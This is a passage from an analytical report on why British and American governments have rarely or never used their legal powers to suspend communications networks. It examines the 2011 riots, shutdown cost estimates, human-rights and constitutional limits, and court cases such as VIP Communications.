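Reason does not describe a written order from Roosevelt or a legal objection from Fly, so Fly seems to have talked the President out of an idea rather than defied a command. Fly could also offer an alternative, because the networks' own stars were available to do the job. The episode is better evidence about takeovers than about shutdowns, since a government that wants to broadcast its message has no reason to silence the network.

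### The Cold War orders

In the early 1950s the government worried that Soviet bombers could find American cities by steering towards the signals of their radio stations. Congress amended subsection (c) in October 1951 to cover other devices that an enemy might use in the same way. In December Truman delegated the power to the FCC in *Executive Order 10312* (Truman Library). The FCC was to prepare plans for reducing radio signals during an attack or when one was imminent, and to carry them out if needed.

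The resulting plan was CONELRAD, short for "control of electromagnetic radiation". On a warning, most stations would leave the air, and the rest would move to two shared frequencies and take turns broadcasting, so that no signal lasted long enough to guide an aircraft. This was a nationwide partial shutdown of broadcasting, prepared in advance under a suspension power. Under limits Truman set, the FCC could not control what stations broadcast, take them over or remove their equipment, and its plans needed the agreement of the Secretary of Defense and the head of the National Security Resources Board. The FCC had to let stations back on the air as soon as national security permitted.

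Stations took part in drills, but no attack came, so the FCC never had to carry out the standing plan in earnest. Truman invoked subsection (c), and the FCC planned and made rules under it. Whether that counts as using the power depends on the definition.

The order's legal basis shows how little the proclamation requirement may restrain a President. Truman relied on an emergency he had proclaimed a year earlier, during the Korean War, which formally remained in force until 1978. Congress tightened the rules in the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which requires a President who relies on a national emergency to name the laws he intends to use, either in the declaration or in a published executive order.

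Later plans focused more on keeping stations on the air. The FCC's *Emergency Broadcast System Plan* (1964) set criteria for authorising stations to operate in a national defence emergency and covered the White House's requirements for presidential messages. Richard Nixon revoked Truman's delegation in 1969, and another 1957 delegation order lasted until 1978. Conaty writes that section 706 then remained in plans for keeping the government running after a nuclear attack, and that George W. Bush's administration took a new interest in it after the September 2001 attacks.

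### Has any President used it?

In an interview with GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, Conaty answered "No" when asked whether any President had ever invoked subsection (a). But an article on his research, the Annenberg School for Communication's *Century-Old Law Could Result in Concerning Executive Control Over Mass Communications*, reports that officials have used the subsection in "seemingly innocuous" ways since 1934.

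The rest of his answer to GBH removes most of the conflict. He said that the government had used the power in the First World War, before Congress put it into the 1934 Act, and that nobody had invoked it since "except for a few sporadic cases". His "No" is literally wrong and the article is right, but he was using it as shorthand for "not in any way that people would notice or object to".

A clear example comes from the Second World War. From 1 November 1942, telephone companies had to put urgent long-distance calls from authorised people and agencies ahead of all others, under an order printed in NAB Reports, the broadcasting industry's newsletter. The first priority went to calls that needed immediate completion for war purposes or to protect life or property, such as arrangements for moving troops during combat. The order cites Roosevelt's wire order of March 1942, which rests on subsection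 (d), so a lawyer could argue about which subsection it used, but in substance it did what subsection (a) describes. Nobody lost their telephone service, although other long-distance callers might have waited longer for a line.

Conaty's other example is *Bendix Aviation Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission*, in which the judges rejected a complaint that the FCC had reassigned radio bands for civil defence without first consulting the public. He describes it as one of the few decisions to deal directly with subsection (a). This case also concerned who could use the airwaves, not a shutdown.

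Roosevelt and his officials used subsection (a) to give war traffic priority. Roosevelt invoked (c) in 1941 to authorize the control and closure of radio stations, and Truman invoked it in 1951 for the CONELRAD plan. Roosevelt invoked (d) in 1942, but there is no proof that anyone closed a wire facility under it. No use of (b), the power to send troops to protect communications, appears in these records.

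There is fairly good evidence that no President has used the section since 1951, at least to close networks. A President who used it on the basis of a national emergency would have to publish an order naming it and, as in Britain, could hardly hide the closure of a large network. Recent commentary supports this. In July 2026 three television networks declined to carry a speech by Donald Trump live, and he threatened their licences. Executive Functions then discussed subsection (c) as the most dangerous step he might take next, and mentioned no earlier President who had used it against a broadcaster.

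## The view that disuse reflects sound judgement

One explanation for the disuse is that ministers and presidents have been right not to act. On this view, the powers are for extreme emergencies, none has arisen in peacetime, and cutting off a network in anything less would do more harm than the threat itself. The evidence on harm supports much of this. But the view also depends on officials having weighed a shutdown and decided against it, and there is less evidence of that.

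### The last-resort argument

The British culture department gave the clearest official version of this view in 2011, when it set the threshold for using the powers at a very serious threat, such as a major cyber attack. It also told Harding that any decision could be appealed to the Competition Appeal Tribunal and would have to comply with the Human Rights Act. In Out-Law News' *Government already has network suspension powers if public order threatened*, Danvers Baillieu, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said that Parliament had passed the Communications Act in the wake of the September 2001 attacks, which suggested that ministers should use the powers "sparingly".

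That threshold was only policy, however, and many emergencies since 2003 have involved the threat to public safety that section 132 requires. It is more likely that they failed the requirement that a suspension be necessary. The claim that no emergency has met the test therefore means that either a milder measure was always enough or a shutdown would have made matters worse.

Defenders of restraint often make the second point. In 2011 the futurologist Ray Hammond asked a London policy forum whether the government should be able to switch off the internet in a full-scale war, since an enemy could learn a great deal by watching online traffic. According to Silicon UK, one attendee answered that cutting vital communications could "disable the country's ability to respond". The department's example has the same problem, because engineers repairing the damage from a cyber attack need working networks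 too.

### What a shutdown costs

The cost estimate that fits Britain best comes from the consultancy Deloitte. *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* puts the average loss from shutting off the whole internet in a highly connected country at $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people, compared with $6.6 million at medium connectivity and $0.6 million at low connectivity. At the highest rate, a country of 68 million people would lose about $160 million a day. Deloitte prepared the study for the Global Network Initiative, and Facebook paid for it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*. Facebook had an obvious interest in a high estimate.

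Even so, the number is useful for comparison. David Cameron, then prime minister, told MPs in his *PM statement on disorder in England* (2011) that insurers expected to pay out more than £200 million for that August's riots. On Deloitte's figures, two days without the internet would have cost the country about as much. But hardly anyone in Britain has proposed a national blackout. Suspending one messaging service, or one city's mobile data for a night, would cost a small fraction of that, so the economic argument against it is much weaker.

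Other methods give very different results. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, estimated the output lost in 81 short shutdowns in 19 countries from the length and scope of each and the population affected. His total was at least $2.4 billion in a year, of which India lost $968 million (Brookings, 2016). Brookings' *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* notes that he left out lost tax revenue and damage to investors' confidence. A reader on the forum page for Boing Boing's *Internet shutdowns cost the world at least $2.4 billion last year* (2016) quotes a passage, which seems to come from West's paper, that puts the cost of a week-long American outage at $54.1 billion or more. That is nearly $8 billion a day, roughly ten times what Deloitte's rate implies for the United States. The internet sector, which the passage puts at 6 per cent of the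 economy, would account for only about $21 billion of the week's loss, so the rest is presumably an allowance for losses in other industries.

These methods ignore the fact that governments order shutdowns during crises, which would damage the economy anyway. The Internet Society tried to correct for this with a two-stage method (Internet Society, 2025). It first predicts shutdowns from conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns, then estimates how a country's output varies with the predicted shutdowns, allowing for differences such as inflation and urbanisation. For this to work, elections and earlier shutdowns must affect the economy only by making new shutdowns more likely. That is doubtful, since an uncertain election can put off investors even without a shutdown.

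In the Internet Society's worked example, a ten-day total shutdown in India in 2021 costs about $83 million. Deloitte's lowest rate would give about that much for a single day in a country of 1.4 billion people. Part of the gap arises because the Internet Society's formula multiplies the loss by the share of that year's shutdowns that were national or regional, which is 35 per cent in the example. It is hard to see why the cost of one shutdown should depend on how many others were of a different type. Without that step, the estimate would be about $237 million, still far below Deloitte's.

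The annual totals are even further apart. *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, by Top10VPN, a review site that campaigns against shutdowns, gives $19.7 billion for the year. In January 2026 the Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* tracker showed about $83 million for the previous twelve months. Top10VPN covers more countries and includes blocked social media and severe slowdowns, but that hardly explains a total more than 200 times larger. A minister could not get a reliable estimate of a shutdown's cost from this literature.

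The minister would not have to pay compensation, though Peter Gradwell, who ran a British internet provider, told Harding that the prospect of compensating a multi-billion-pound industry would restrain the government. Under section 132, Ofcom can order the provider to pay instead.

GDP is a poor measure of the gravest harms, such as failed emergency calls. Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Kept in the Dark* (2018), a study of Indian shutdowns, lists ambulances, medical services and banks among the services harmed. Context's *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026) describes similar damage to financial services and online trade. Britain has become more exposed since 2011 because phone companies have been moving landlines onto broadband. The dial-up connections that some Egyptians fell back on that year would be little use here now.

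Indian governments know these harms and order shutdowns anyway. Mishi Choudhary, an Indian civil-liberties activist, told The Japan Times (2023) that shutdowns had "become the first tool in their toolkit". Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that the authorities have cut off entire districts to stop cheating in exams. India's legal framework differs from Britain's, but the comparison shows that governments can be willing to order very harmful shutdowns, so harm explains British restraint only if British officials took it into account.

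### Whether shutdowns reduce violence

Governments that order shutdowns usually say they are preventing violence. Jan Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) tested this on India, whose state governments had carried out about half of the world's known shutdowns. It found that shutdowns were much more strongly associated with increases in violent collective action than with peaceful protest. Rydzak's explanation is that violence needs less coordination. People can't easily hold a march if they can't tell one another when and where it starts, but a crowd already on the street can riot without a plan. However, peaceful action increased where the state used violence during a shutdown.

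This does not prove that shutdowns cause riots. Officials cut off places where they expect trouble, so violence might have followed anyway, and might even have been worse with the network on. There is also evidence that their motives are political. *Strategic disruptions* (Miner, 2025) found that Indian shutdowns mostly occurred where support for the ruling party was lower, after violence by the opposition and before the military escalated its own violence. Some of the later violence may therefore have been the government's doing. *Digital Barricades and Blackouts* (Madapathi, 2024) found that many Indian shutdowns increased the spread of misinformation. Together, these studies leave the claim that shutdowns calm unrest poorly supported, but they do not show that shutdowns inflame it.

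The British study, *Social Media Censorship in Times of Political Unrest* (Casilli and Tubaro, 2012), is a computer simulation of a city in which aggrieved people turn violent if they see no police nearby, or see enough fellow protesters to outweigh the police. Censorship limits how far each person can see. People who can see far move towards the spot with the most active protesters, as rioters with smartphones might. Under total censorship, violence rose to its maximum and stayed there. With no censorship, average violence was at its lowest and the city returned to complete calm between outbursts.

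The simulation supports restraint less than its averages suggest. Outbursts appeared to be larger without censorship, and a minister facing a single night of rioting may care more about the peak than the average. Casilli and Tubaro also ran the model for 1,000 steps without deciding whether a step stood for an hour or a month, so it resembles lasting censorship more than a two-night suspension. They based the behaviour of their simulated rioters on rapid fieldwork with a few informants.

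None of this research was available in August 2011, so British officials had to rely on their own experience and on what the police and the companies told them. As late as 2019, an article in ThePrint, an Indian news site, noted that researchers had only recently begun to ask whether shutdowns worked.

### The riots of August 2011

On 4 August 2011 police shot dead Mark Duggan, aged 29, in Tottenham, north London. Peaceful demonstrations gave way to looting and arson, which spread across London and then to other cities. Some rioters organised over BlackBerry Messenger, a service run by the Canadian phone maker Research in Motion (RIM). During the disorder David Lammy, the MP for Tottenham, called for the service to be suspended.

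Tim Godwin, the acting commissioner of the Metropolitan Police, told the Commons home affairs committee on 16 August that he and his team had thought about shutting down Twitter "a few times". According to The Drum's *Met Chief considered shutting Twitter during London riots* (2011), they did not because they discovered that the police had no legal power to do so. Godwin had also discussed a change in the law with the government.

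Cameron had raised the idea in Parliament on 11 August. He said the government was working with the police, the intelligence services and industry to see whether it would be right to stop people communicating online "when we know they are plotting violence, disorder and criminality". That could have meant closing suspects' accounts or shutting down a whole service. The riots were already subsiding when he spoke. The number of officers on London's streets had risen from 6,000 to almost 16,000, and Cameron told MPs that the police were making good progress in restoring order.

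Much of the debate that followed overlooked section 132. A commentator in Mondaq's *Shutting Down Twitter* (18 August 2011) did not believe that any law let the government order a phone company to shut down because of a threat. Section 132 did, and it had been fully in force for more than seven years. The culture department had discussed it with *The Independent* that year.

On 24 August, the Home Office's *Theresa May to chair social media meeting* (2011) announced that the home secretary would meet the companies the next day to discuss "whether and how" to stop people communicating when they were plotting disorder. The department also spoke of denying access to customers whom the police had identified as perpetrators, which is much narrower than suspending a network.

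Theresa May, the culture secretary Jeremy Hunt and a Foreign Office minister met police chiefs, Facebook, Twitter and RIM on 25 August. Afterwards a Home Office spokesman told Reuters that the government "did not seek any additional powers to close down social media networks" (Ambrogi, 2011). Channel 4 News' *Govt ‘not seeking powers’ to shut down social media networks* (2011) described the decision as also covering telecoms networks.

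Accounts of the meeting differ. Dunt, in *Home secretary vs Twitter*, thought it unclear whether anyone had raised a shutdown, whereas Stevenson, in *Social media ‘safe’ from riots shutdown*, reported that the companies had persuaded the ministers that shutdown powers were unnecessary. The Home Office's notice, *Social media industry representatives visit Home Office* (2011), mentions only cooperation. Hunt, whom the press identified as the minister holding the section 132 power, was at the meeting, so anyone who wanted to discuss using it could have raised it with him.

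In September Godwin gave the committee a different reason for leaving Twitter on. He said the police had found it useful for getting their own messages out, and "on reflection we felt it would have been net negative to turn it off". Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, said any gain in security would not make up for the loss of civil liberties. A Home Office source told Stevenson that the department would not seek extra powers, though it refused to rule out a ban later.

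Another hearing that month showed that the government already had the power to suspend networks. Richard Allan of Facebook said his company had found only a handful of cases of serious organisation by rioters, and Twitter's general counsel called suspending social networks an "absolutely horrible idea". Stephen Bates, who ran RIM in Britain, said his company would meet its obligations if the government used the Communications Act.

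The committee reported in December. Pinsent Masons recorded that none of its witnesses recommended a shutdown, and that Lammy had changed his mind because the police had restored order without one. The committee concluded that switching off social media during widespread disorder would be "actively unhelpful". According to UK Parliament's *Home Affairs Committee concludes police failed to appreciate magnitude of riot task* (2011), it found that flooding the streets with police ended the riots. It thought television had also helped spread the disorder by relaying the impression that the police had lost control.

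The independent panel on the riots agreed in March 2012, warning that "viral silence may have as many dangers as viral noise" (quoted in Techdirt's *Independent Panel Compares London Riots To Arab Spring*, 2012). Ministers never proposed the new power.

The outcome partly supports the sound-judgement view. People with relevant knowledge considered switching off social media and gave good reasons for rejecting it. If extra police were enough, a suspension was unnecessary, and section 132 would not have allowed one. But nearly all of this reasoning came after the riots, and it concerned websites and apps more than phone networks. The reason Godwin gave closest to the events was that the police lacked the legal power. His two accounts are compatible, but only the later one is evidence of judgement, because the earlier one describes a legal barrier.

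### Emergencies in which a power might have fitted

The riots are one of at least four British emergencies since 2003 in which ministers could plausibly have considered section 132.

| Emergency | Why a suspension might have fitted | Public evidence that officials considered one |
|---|---|---|
| London bombings, July 2005 | Fear of further bombs | Police had a mobile network restricted near Aldgate, without section 132 |
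| English riots, August 2011 | Rioters organised by phone | Police considered shutting Twitter; ministers discussed new powers |
| WannaCry cyber attack, May 2017 | Malicious software spread between computers, including those of hospitals | None known |
| Riots of summer 2024 | False claims spread online after the Southport murders | None known |

None of these is known to have led a minister to consider using section 132. WannaCry matters most because it came closest to the department's example of when to act. A suspension might well have backfired, because the software checked a particular web address before it locked a computer's files, and stopped if it got an answer. Once a researcher had registered that address, cutting infected hospitals off from the internet would have allowed more files to be locked. That would have been an excellent reason not to use section 132, but there is no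 public sign that any minister considered it.

The 2024 riots also gave ministers a reason not to suspend networks. *Quick fixes not enough to address policing lessons of summer 2024 disorder* (Jacques, 2025) reports the home affairs committee's finding that an information vacuum had let disinformation flourish. A shutdown would have blocked official corrections as well as some of the false claims.

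The outcome in these cases was probably right, but that does not show that anyone made a good decision. A minister who had never heard of section 132 would have left the same public record as one who studied it and decided not to use it. "No emergency was serious enough" explains the disuse only if someone compared the emergency with the power at the time. Otherwise it is a judgement other people made afterwards, and it gives little assurance about an emergency in which a suspension would help.

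Cameron chaired COBRA, the government's emergency committee, on three days during the week of the riots. Its minutes, or any advice officials wrote for Hunt, might show whether anyone raised section 132. If someone did, and ministers gave reasons for not using it, the sound-judgement view would be much stronger.

The American record supports this view better. James Fly talked Roosevelt out of taking over a radio network in 1941, and in 1943 the FCC rejected a wartime suspension of AM broadcasting and announced the decision. SOP 303 requires a federal office to ask whether each requested mobile shutdown is necessary, but the public cannot tell how often the answer has been no.

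### Whether an unused power still has an effect

Defenders can reply that disuse could be a sign that a power is working. The power might deter people from causing an emergency, or help ministers get cooperation from companies that know a binding order could follow.

Deterrence is an implausible explanation in the British case. Someone already risking prison for looting is unlikely to stop for fear of losing a messaging service, and few people seem to have known that the power existed.

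The bargaining argument is stronger. On 6 September 2011 a minister told the House of Lords that the companies had committed to removing illegal content and, when appropriate, closing accounts, including at the request of the police. In the same answer, the minister said the government was not seeking additional powers to close down social networks (Parallel Parliament, *Public Disorder*, 2011). That looks like a trade in which the companies cooperated and the government dropped the threat of a new law.

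But ministers publicly threatened new legislation rather than the use of section 132, which was already law. The companies also had other reasons to help, such as their reputations and their existing legal duty to give the police customer data. Section 132 could have strengthened the ministers' bargaining position on 25 August only if the companies knew about it, and the first clear sign that any of them did is Bates's answer to MPs the following month.

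## The view that legal and institutional barriers prevent use

Tim Godwin told MPs in August 2011 that the police had left Twitter on because they had no power to turn it off. A broader version of his answer could explain why suspension powers generally go unused. Officials may sometimes want a shutdown, but the law or the workings of government stop them or delay them until the need has passed.

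The best evidence for this view would be a case in which a minister asked for a suspension and was talked out of it by lawyers. No such case under section 132 is public. The alternative is to examine how hard each barrier is to overcome, and whether governments have overcome similar barriers when using other powers.

### Necessity and proportionality

The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for British public authorities to breach the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. Suspending a network would interfere with the Article 10 right to freedom of expression, and probably with the rights to private life and freedom of assembly. The government may restrict these rights if doing so has a basis in law, serves an aim such as public safety, and is necessary and proportionate.

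In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the Supreme Court set out four questions that British judges ask to assess proportionality: whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure is rationally connected to it, whether something less intrusive would have worked, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. A national blackout would probably fail because milder measures would be available in almost any emergency. Shutting down one operator's masts in Leeds for six hours while police defused bombs could well pass. Human-rights law therefore limits how large and long a suspension can be more than it prevents suspensions altogether.

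Ministers could also lose in court, as the Treasury did in *Bank Mellat*. In 2009 it ordered British financial firms to stop dealing with an Iranian bank because of concerns about Iran's nuclear programme. The judges quashed the order, partly because the Treasury had singled out one bank without a good reason and partly because it had not heard the bank first. A provider could likewise complain that section 132 promises it a hearing only after Ofcom's direction. In a real emergency the government could reply that there was no time for an earlier one.

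The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, whose rulings British judges must take into account, has decided cases both ways. In January 2026 it found that Russia had breached Article 10 by restricting access to social media platforms, according to *European Court of Human Rights*, from the London barristers' group Doughty Street Chambers. The court decided 23 cases together, two of them brought by Twitter and Meta.

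Ukraine did better at the European Court of Human Rights. In 2017 its president imposed sanctions that made internet providers block the Russian social networks VKontakte and Odnoklassniki, along with Yandex and Mail.ru. Four users complained, and the court declared their case inadmissible. According to UNN's *ECtHR declares complaints about blocking Russian internet services in Ukraine inadmissible*, a news report based on a statement from the Ukrainian justice ministry, the court's reasons included that the sanctions were aimed at the companies, that similar services were available, and that users could legally reach the blocked sites through a VPN. The judges also feared that treating everyone who lost access to a social network as a victim would allow millions of people to apply, according to sud.ua's *ЄСПЛ*, an account on a Ukrainian legal news site.

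UNN adds that the court accepted the blocking as necessary and proportionate. That report needs some caution, since the ministry was on the winning side and at least two of the applicants seem to have failed because they could not show that they were victims. The decision also concerned blocking, which left users with alternatives. Suspending a network would remove those too, so its customers would have a much better legal claim.

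### Appeals against a suspension

A provider, and possibly its customers, can appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court, because the *Communications Act 2003* gives this right to any "person affected" by the minister's direction to Ofcom. Ofcom's own direction to the provider also seems open to appeal, because section 132 is not in the Act's list of *Decisions not subject to appeal*.

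The government cited this right of appeal as a safeguard in 2011, when the tribunal decided such cases on the merits and could ask whether the minister had made the right decision. Since 31 July 2017 the tribunal has had to apply the principles of judicial review, which means asking only whether the decision was lawful, rational and fair. Appeals against a minister's milder directions under section 5 are still decided on the merits, so a company can get a fuller review of an instruction about radio licences than of an order that shuts it down. Parliament may not have intended this, since most of the decisions it moved to the lighter test in 2017 were Ofcom's own.

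If the tribunal finds that the minister acted unlawfully, it can quash the direction and send the matter back to him. But the appeal sections do not lift a suspension while the tribunal considers the case. Unless the provider won an emergency order, a two-night shutdown would be over long before the judgment. The right to appeal is therefore a barrier mainly because ministers might fear losing later.

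### The VIP Communications case

The best evidence of how British judges treat a minister's security orders to Ofcom comes from a dispute over GSM gateways. These devices contain SIM cards and route landline calls straight onto a mobile network, which used to be cheaper. The network then records the number and location of the gateway's SIM card instead of the caller's. This worried the Home Office because the police and intelligence agencies rely on the caller's details.

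Companies that ran gateways for several customers needed a licence from Ofcom. On 6 July 2017 Ofcom announced that it would drop the requirement. The law obliged it to do so if it was satisfied that certain conditions were met, such as the absence of radio interference, but these did not include national security. On 25 September the security minister directed Ofcom under section 5(2) of the Communications Act to keep the requirement.

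VIP Communications, a former gateway company in liquidation since 2010, asked the High Court to quash the direction. It argued that a minister's power to direct how Ofcom carries out its functions did not extend to telling Ofcom not to perform a legal duty. It did not dispute the security concerns.

In April 2019 the High Court agreed and quashed the direction. Mr Justice Morris held that Parliament would have needed clear words to let a minister override a duty imposed by an Act. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision in *VIP Communications Ltd (In Liquidation), R (On the Application Of) v The* (2020), which summarises his reasons. He read the power to give directions narrowly partly because ministers had other ways to protect national security, including the more drastic power of suspension under section 132 if a problem arose in a particular case.

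Commentary written in 2020 does not cover the government's next appeal, which it won. In *R (on the application of VIP Communications Ltd (In Liquidation)) v Secretary* (2023), decided on 8 March, five UK Supreme Court judges unanimously held that the minister had the power to give the direction. Lord Richards, who gave the judgment, thought it "beyond argument" that Parliament had meant the government to stay responsible for national security, and wrote that Ofcom was "in no sense equipped" for that role. In his view, Ofcom carries out its functions both when it makes a regulation and when it follows an instruction not to make one. He also found it implausible that Ofcom had to refuse an exemption that would harm regional cohesion but had to grant one that would endanger the country.

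The ruling makes it hard to argue that having to act through an independent regulator is a serious legal barrier. Ofcom has even less room to refuse under section 132, which expressly requires it to comply, though it could slow a minister down by raising practical objections. But the VIP challenge came from a defunct company, and Ofcom took part only as an interested party.

The judgment leaves a provider one argument. Lord Richards rejected a general rule that ministers need clear words to override a regulator's duties, but he kept the stricter approach for powers that override fundamental rights. He noted that neither duty in the case infringed any rights. A suspension, however, would affect free expression. This argument should not defeat an ordinary suspension, because section 132 is explicit about suspending services. It could matter if a minister used the power to "restrict" a service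 in a less obvious way, for example by making a messaging company filter out certain words.

### The limits on an American President

In the United States, the First Amendment is probably the most serious legal obstacle to a shutdown. American judges apply a strong presumption against orders that stop speech in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed that publication would harm national security.

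A network shutdown stops speech whatever its content, so judges might apply a less strict test of whether the order restricts much more speech than it needs to and whether people have other ways to communicate. A state lost on that test in *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), when the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from many social media sites. If a state may not keep convicted criminals off those sites, a President would struggle to justify shutting down a whole city's networks for a week. A few hours without mobile service around a suspected bomb would be much easier to defend.

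Section 706 contains no protection for speech. In his article for CERL, Conaty recommends adding such protection to the priority power in subsection (a), modelled on a section of the same Act that forbids the FCC to interfere with free speech by radio. He also recommends a fast route to the federal appeals court. The First Amendment binds the President even without these changes, but without the fast route, a company that received an order would have to find another way to challenge it in court.

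The need for a proclamation is a weaker barrier, since the President issues it himself. The Act defines neither a national emergency nor a threat of war, as Frederick Joyce, a telecommunications lawyer, notes in JURIST. Conaty found that the FCC's rules define a wartime emergency as one that permits the President to use his war powers under section 706, which is circular.

Judges have mostly deferred to Presidents who took over communications in wartime. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), a case about Woodrow Wilson's takeover of the telephone system, the Supreme Court held that a claim that the President had abused a power he did have was "beyond the reach of judicial power". A federal court in New York likewise refused to examine his reasons for seizing the undersea cables.

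*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is usually cited against these cases. Harry Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks. But no statute authorised that seizure. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised him to act and weakest when he acts against its will, and later judges have treated his opinion as the main test. The Court applied this test in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), when it upheld orders moving frozen Iranian assets out of the country as part of the deal to free American hostages.

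Jackson's test applies differently to section 706 orders over radio and over wires. In a proclaimed national emergency, a President who closed mobile masts would be doing what Congress had allowed, but one who closed home fibre lines would not. *Youngstown* would therefore be a real obstacle to closing the fibre lines and only a small one to closing the masts.

Compensation is unlikely to deter a President either. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the Supreme Court made the government pay for losses at a coal mine it had seized to avert a strike. But in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Court refused to compensate the owners of gold mines that the government had ordered to close during the Second World War. These cases, like the wording of section 706, make it cheaper for the government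 to close a business than to take it over and run it.

### Procedure, responsibility and blame

Even a minister who was confident about the law would have to get the order written and carried out. There is no known published procedure for using section 132, and no known exercise in which officials rehearsed using it, though either might exist in secret, as SOP 303 did. Without a procedure, officials would have to decide during the emergency which services to name, whom to call at each provider and how to warn hospitals. Improvising in this way caused problems during the New York tunnel shutdown of 2005.

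It is also unclear which Secretary of State should propose a suspension. The technology department oversees the Act and deals with the providers, but the Home Office is responsible for the police and the Security Service and would often hear of a threat first. In 2011 the home secretary led the talks on social media, although the press took section 132 to be the culture secretary's power. The gateway dispute shows that departments can overcome this problem when they have time. The Home Office considered a range of options and then used another department's Act to direct Ofcom, but this took nearly twelve weeks from Ofcom's announcement.

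The technical knowledge needed for a lawful order is also scattered. To prove that a suspension is necessary, the government has to explain why nothing milder would work, and the provider's engineers are the ones who know what else the network can do. Ministers can get expert advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, but the centre does not run the mobile networks.

Fear of blame may also discourage ministers from using the power. If a person dies because an emergency call failed during a suspension, the public will know which minister signed the order. A minister who never raises section 132 will rarely have to explain why. The committee of MPs that investigated the 2011 riots criticised the police's tactics, and no one seems to have criticised ministers for not using the power. This is an inference from ministers' incentives, since no British minister has publicly given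 fear of blame as a reason for not acting. But such fear would affect a minister even when a suspension was justified, which makes it a more worrying barrier than the Human Rights Act.

### How disuse reinforces itself

Each year without an order makes the next one harder to give, because officials gain no experience and judges make no rulings that lawyers could rely on. Section 5 of the Communications Act shows how long the uncertainty can last. Gateway companies first tested the section in *Recall Support Services*, about ten years after it came into force. In the lead judgment on appeal in 2014, which the Court of Appeal quotes in its VIP ruling, the judge observed that ministers had never given a relevant direction under it. He said that how the section fitted with Ofcom's duty had "never been put to the test in practice", and he left the question open. The judges who considered it over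 the next nine years disagreed with one another.

| Year | Court | Could a section 5 direction stop Ofcom from performing its duty to exempt equipment? |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | High Court | Yes |
| 2014 | Court of Appeal | Doubtful, but not decided |
| 2019 | High Court | No |
| 2020 | Court of Appeal | No |
| 2023 | Supreme Court | Yes |

The companies in *Recall* even argued that the government could not rely on section 5 because it had never given a direction under that section. The judges rejected this argument because the old licensing rules had stayed in force and ministers had not needed to act. Still, a government lawyer would notice that opponents can cite a power's disuse to challenge it.

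Section 132 leaves at least as many questions open, including how much evidence a minister needs for reasonable grounds, whether customers can appeal, and how a tribunal would handle secret intelligence about the threat. A lawyer advising at short notice would probably warn that the order carried legal risk, and a cautious minister would choose a measure that had been used before. Because section 132 would remain unused, the same questions would still be open when the next minister considered it.

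People also forget powers that nobody uses, as much of the debate over the 2011 riots showed, and governments write new powers without testing the old ones. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave ministers purpose-built powers over equipment in telecoms networks, which they used against Huawei the following year. Parliament also told the tribunal to decide appeals against some of Ofcom's decisions under the new regime without taking "any special account of the merits". A lawyer choosing between powers now has more guidance on the newer ones.

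CERL's article describes most of the US case law on subsection (a) as more than a century old, from the time of telegraphs and wired telephones, and "enormously deferential" to the President. The lack of recent rulings might lead a cautious President to hold back, but a bold one could rely on the old cases and expect to win.

Legal uncertainty did not stop the Home Office either. In 2014 an appeal judge called the wording of section 5 "problematic" for exactly the purpose the department intended. Three years later the department used it anyway, and lost twice in court before it won. A department can therefore use an untested power if it wants the result badly enough and can accept years of litigation. It is much less certain that a minister would take the same risk overnight for a suspension that might last two days.

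### Drastic powers that governments did use

Governments bound by the same courts and rights have taken drastic steps in other fields, sometimes with very little preparation. In October 2008, as Iceland's banks collapsed, the British Treasury froze the UK assets of Landsbanki, one of those banks. It used a power in a 2001 anti-terrorism Act, apparently for the first time, and the order took effect the day it was made. The legal test resembled the one in section 132, because the Treasury had to reasonably believe that someone abroad was likely to harm the British economy.

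In March 2020 ministers used a 1984 public-health Act to order almost everyone in England to stay at home. The order restricted more rights for more people than any plausible network suspension would. In December 2020 the Court of Appeal rejected a challenge to the regulations. American judges were stricter about some pandemic rules, and in November 2020, eight months into the pandemic, the Supreme Court blocked New York's limits on attendance at religious services.

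In May 2024, during riots in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, the French government blocked TikTok there for two weeks. France is bound by the same Article 10 as Britain. Its highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, refused to lift the block while it was in force. In April 2025 the court ruled that the block had been unlawful because the government had set no time limit and had not tried milder measures first. France blocked one app and did not suspend a network, but the case suggests that human-rights law would probably not prevent a British shutdown, though a court might rule it unlawful a year later.

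Institutional barriers can also give way quickly. On the morning of 11 September 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest suitable airport. It had never done so before, and Ben Sliney, the official who gave the order, was on his first day as national operations manager. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely. But the agency already gave pilots instructions every minute, and people could see the danger on television. A British minister who wanted to suspend a network would have to give orders, through Ofcom, to companies whose equipment the minister's department does not run.

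TikTok's treatment in the United States is the best evidence that political blame can stop a shutdown when the law does not. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would in effect ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and on 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law against a First Amendment challenge. The Biden administration, which had three days left in office, said it would leave enforcement to its successor. TikTok briefly took itself offline. Donald Trump then suspended enforcement by executive order, and CERL quotes his stated aim of "saving a platform used by 170 million Americans".

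## The view that governments get the same result by quieter means

On this view, the formal powers to suspend networks go unused in Britain and the United States because officials can get the same result with less trouble through informal requests, narrower orders and secret directions. Officials have certainly used such means, but it is harder to show that they used them in place of the formal powers. That would require cases in which the person who asked could have obtained a binding order instead, and in which asking achieved as much as the order would have.

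### The shutdown near Aldgate

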